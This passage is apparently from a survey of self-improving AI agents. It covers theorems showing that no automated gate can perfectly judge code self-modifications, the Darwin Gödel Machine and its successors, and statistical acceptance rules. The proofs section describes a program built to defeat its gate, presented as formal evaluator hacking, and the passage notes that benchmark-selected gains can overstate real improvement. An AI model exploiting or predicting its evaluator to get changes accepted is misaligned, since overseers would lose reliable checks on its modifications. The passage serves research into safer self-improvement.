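The result limits how far agents can trust the agents they build, but it doesn't prevent them from building better ones. A parent could write a more intelligent child without knowing that the child is truthful, or learn from tests that the child is usually right. The result also allows the endless series of rewrites that Fallenstein and Soares describe, because each version trusts only some of the next version's conclusions. Because Alexander's score ignores actions and running time, a parent could fully trust a child that scores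 lower on his scale but higher on Υ.

### A program that is good only if the gate rejects it

A gate does not have to use proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automated gate could accept every improvement and reject every other change. They require the gate to be a program, $V(p,q)$, that always halts and outputs 1 to accept $q$ as a replacement for $p$ or 0 to reject it.

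They use a very simple score. $J(p)$ is 1 if the program $p$ halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise it is 0. A program $q$ is an improvement on $p$ if $J(q) > J(p)$. Suppose a perfect gate $V$ exists, and let $p$ be a program that just outputs 0, so that $J(p) = 0$. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program $q$ that, on input 0, runs the gate on itself and outputs the opposite of the verdict:

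$$q(0) = 1 - V(p,q).$$

The gate always halts, so it either accepts or rejects $q$. If it accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$. If it rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases, so a perfect gate cannot exist.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem, because once $p$ is fixed, being an improvement on $p$ is a non-trivial property of the function that $q$ computes. But their proof also produces a specific program on which a given gate fails. This is a formal version of *evaluator hacking*, in which a system learns to predict its evaluator and exploits it.

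Moser and colleagues extend the result to an easier task that Rice's theorem does not cover. A *searcher* only has to pick one improvement from an endless list of proposals, if the list contains one, rather than judge every candidate. It can also read the program that generates the list. Moser and colleagues construct a list that contains a program $q$ followed by copies of $p$. The program $q$ computes what the searcher picks from this list, then outputs 0 if the pick is $q$ and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If it does not pick $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list.

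The argument requires only that the score depend solely on a program's input–output behaviour and that some behaviour score higher than another. The candidate then behaves in the lower-scoring way if the gate accepts it and in the higher-scoring way if the gate rejects it. An agent's program computes an action from each history, so its expected reward meets both conditions, as does the uncomputable score Υ. Scores that count running time do not meet the first condition, because two programs with the same outputs can get different scores.

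Random choices don't help the gate. Suppose a gate tosses coins, halts for every sequence of tosses, and is wrong at most a third of the time for each pair of programs. Another program could then simulate all the sequences and take the majority verdict, which would make it a perfect gate, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an agent to construct a bad candidate that passes, but such a candidate still exists, and the agent may learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that relies on a person's judgment, because a person isn't a program of this kind, but the person may still be wrong.

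### Improvements that a proof-based gate must miss

A gate can easily avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing improvements by accepting everything. A gate that requires a proof that each change is an improvement is a more useful compromise. If its axioms are true, it accepts only real improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many.

A computer can generate all possible proofs and so list every pair $(p,q)$ for which $q$ provably improves on $p$. If this list left out only finitely many real improvements, a programmer could add them by hand, and a program could then list every improvement.

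Now let $q$ be a program that always outputs 1. It improves on $p$ exactly when $p$ does not output 1 on input 0. If the list left out only finitely many improvements, one could add them and then run $p$ alongside the list until either $p$ output 1 or the pair $(p,q)$ appeared. This would decide for every program whether it outputs 1 on input 0, which is impossible. The list must therefore leave out infinitely many improvements.

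With this score, the old program is the hard one to judge. Once $p$ is known to fail, a finished run in which $q$ outputs 1 proves that $q$ is better. The gate misses an improvement when the old program runs forever but no proof shows that it does. With more complicated scores, the new program can be just as hard to judge. Moser and colleagues don't estimate how many of the missed improvements would matter in practice.

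### Time limits restore a guarantee for a different score

Moser and colleagues make a perfect gate possible again by changing the score. $J_T(p)$ is 1 only if $p$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps. The searcher considers at most $B$ proposals and allows at most $T_E$ steps to generate each one. It runs $p$ and the proposals for up to $T$ steps each and picks the first proposal that scores higher than $p$. If $T$ and $T_E$ are both a million and $B$ is 100, this takes about 201 million simulated steps. If any of these proposals is an improvement under $J_T$, the searcher will find one.

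The earlier trick fails because $q$ has to run the searcher, which takes more than $T$ steps. Time runs out before $q$ can give the opposite answer, so $q$ scores 0.

The same approach works for expected reward under stricter conditions. The numbers of rounds, actions and observations must be finite, all probabilities and rewards must be computable fractions, and the agent's time for each action must be limited. The searcher can then go through every possible history. With two observations and ten rounds, there are at most 1,024 complete histories for each agent. If rewards or probabilities can be arbitrary computable real numbers, a program may be unable to determine whether two scores are equal. A gate can still accept a change once it has established that the gain exceeds some margin.

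These guarantees apply only to the bounded score. In another construction by Moser and colleagues, a series of accepted updates steadily makes a program worse. Take six tasks, each of which a program solves by outputting 1. The true score counts all tasks that it eventually solves, while the bounded score counts only those solved within $T$ steps. The original program solves all six tasks but deliberately waits too long before answering. Each update speeds up one answer and makes another wrong:

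| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 1–6 | None | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 2–5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 1–3 | None | 4–6 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that measures the bounded score perfectly accepts all three updates, which raise that score from 0 to 3 but lower the true score from 6 to 3. None of the programs tries to predict or deceive the gate. The gate cannot detect the loss because only answers that arrive after the time limit are affected.

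Whether this is a real loss depends on the user. Someone willing to wait would prefer the original program, but someone who needs every answer within the time limit would prefer the last one. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would show that the original program gives late answers that the last one doesn't.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

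Systems that researchers have built replace proof with testing. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that edits its own Python code and tests the result on programming benchmarks. The program can change its tools, its instructions to a language model and the way it organises the work, but the language model stays fixed. Since editing its own code is also a programming task, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that does better on the benchmarks will also be better at improving itself.

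The system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and view or replace whole files. It keeps an archive of this agent's descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores and fewer children are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance. The parent examines records of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code to make a child, which the system then tests.

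The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Its benchmark score instead affects how often it becomes a parent. Performance can therefore decline temporarily over a series of changes. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, included two that scored lower than their parents.

To save money, the system first tests each child agent on ten tasks and gives more tasks to those that do well. On SWE-bench, the most promising agents get 200. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the agents used o3-mini for the tests, and the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes included adding tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and making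 several attempts at a task before keeping the best one.

Zhang and colleagues compared the system with two simpler versions. One always used the original agent to write the changes, and its progress soon slowed. The other kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, so one bad change could hold back everything that followed. Both did worse than the full system, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements and that the archive helped.

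Choosing the best of many agents by their test scores exaggerates the gain. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. With 50 tasks, the standard error of a score near 38% is about 7 points, so some agents will look good by luck. Zhang and colleagues also note that the language models had probably seen SWE-bench during training, while Polyglot is less widely used.

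The improvements carried over to other models and tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original score. The agent developed on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, rising from 20.0% to 24.5%. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The system could not change its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

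### Later systems

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine as the next step in this line of work. As in Wang's model of self-improvement, an agent can be valuable mainly because of the successors it produces. The Huxley–Gödel Machine therefore evaluates an agent by its *clade*, the agent and all its descendants.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system uses *Thompson sampling* to choose which agent to develop further. For each clade, it draws a random success rate that is plausible given the results so far, and it favours the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range of plausible rates, so it is sometimes chosen even if its early results were poor. The system's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of each clade would be enough to simulate a Gödel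 machine. In practice, the system has to estimate these values from a limited number of tests on the descendants it has produced.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) shares information between separate lines of descent. The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluation criteria along with the agents, so scores may rise partly because the test changed.

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, ask whether a system can improve without testing its successors on tasks. Their system, ELITE, prompts a language model to find seven weaknesses in the current agent's code and fix each one in a separate copy. The model then compares the working copies and writes a new agent that combines the compatible changes. Automatic checks test only whether the new agent runs properly, and if it fails, the system keeps the old one.

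Ren and colleagues also ran the Darwin and Huxley–Gödel machines from the same starting agent. These two systems used 60 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro to guide their search, and the final comparison used the same 60 tasks. No system used the other two benchmarks during its search. The results are averages over three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
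|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The two systems that selected by test results gained more than 26 points on the tasks they had used, but at most 1.3 points on the other benchmarks. A gate that relied on the 60 tasks would have greatly overestimated the general improvement. Much more of the gain carried over in the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. Ren and colleagues started with a much more successful agent, which may have had fewer general weaknesses left to fix. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Huxley–Gödel Machine gained 6 and 8 points on the two other benchmarks, but this was a single run.

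ELITE's results do not show that testing is unnecessary. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, the average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. In one run examined afterwards, the score on the 60 tasks rose from 60.0% to 86.7% over five accepted updates, but it fell twice along the way and the system could not detect this. Its choices depend on the language model's judgement of what makes a good program, which may be less reliable for changes unlike those in its training data.

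### A statistical guarantee for accepting changes

In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a rule for accepting changes that makes harmful ones unlikely without requiring proof. They consider agents that change their instructions, code and tools but keep the same language model. The danger is that a new version may solve tasks the old one failed but do worse on tasks the old one solved.

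Let $Z$ be the old agent's failure rate and $L$ the amount that better results on failed tasks add to the overall average reward. Let $\delta$ be the largest average change allowed on previously successful tasks. In the worst case, that change is entirely a loss, so the overall gain is at least

$$L-(1-Z)\delta.$$

If the agent fails 40% of its tasks and a change raises the average reward on those tasks by 0.2, then $L$ is 0.08. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the other tasks can reduce the overall average by at most 0.03, so the change raises the overall average by at least 0.05. Because the tester has only estimates of these quantities, the gate subtracts a margin for error. If the estimates of $L$, $Z$ and the change on successful tasks could each be wrong by 0.02, the guaranteed gain falls to about 0.017.

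Cai and colleagues call this a *Two-Gate* rule, like the earlier rule by Wang and colleagues. The second condition in the earlier rule limits the set of predictors the agent can reach, while this one limits changes in performance on tasks the agent already solves. If the tester collects suitable new data after each accepted change, the guaranteed gains add up over a series of updates, and the total probability of error stays limited. For example, a 0.25% chance of error at each of 20 steps gives at most a 5% chance in total. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Moser and colleagues, because the gate can miss improvements and has a small chance of accepting a bad change.

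The rule stops working once the agent is good enough. Suppose the agent solves 90% of its tasks, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the rule allows for a loss of 0.09. Even a perfect successor can gain only 0.1, so the rule must reject it if the margin for error is above 0.01. A second rule avoids this by measuring the successor's actual losses on tasks the agent already solves instead of assuming the worst. But as the agent approaches a perfect score, the possible gains shrink and become harder to detect. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the minimum expected number of test runs at least doubles each time the gap to a perfect score halves.

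Their experiment shows how many apparent improvements a cautious gate can reject. They generated 288 modifications of agents that solve data-science problems. In later tests on separate tasks, about a third appeared to meet the requirements, although three runs per task left considerable uncertainty. The gate had accepted only two. It rejected one modification with an estimated gain of 0.146 on failed tasks, well above the required 0.05, because with only 48 validation tasks the lower end of the confidence interval was 0.038. Further tests indicated that this modification was a real improvement.

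An accepted change can also make later progress impossible. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first update improves performance, but the new agent can no longer generate any modification that meets the requirements. A gate that compares only two programs' current performance would accept this update because it doesn't measure how well the successor can improve itself.
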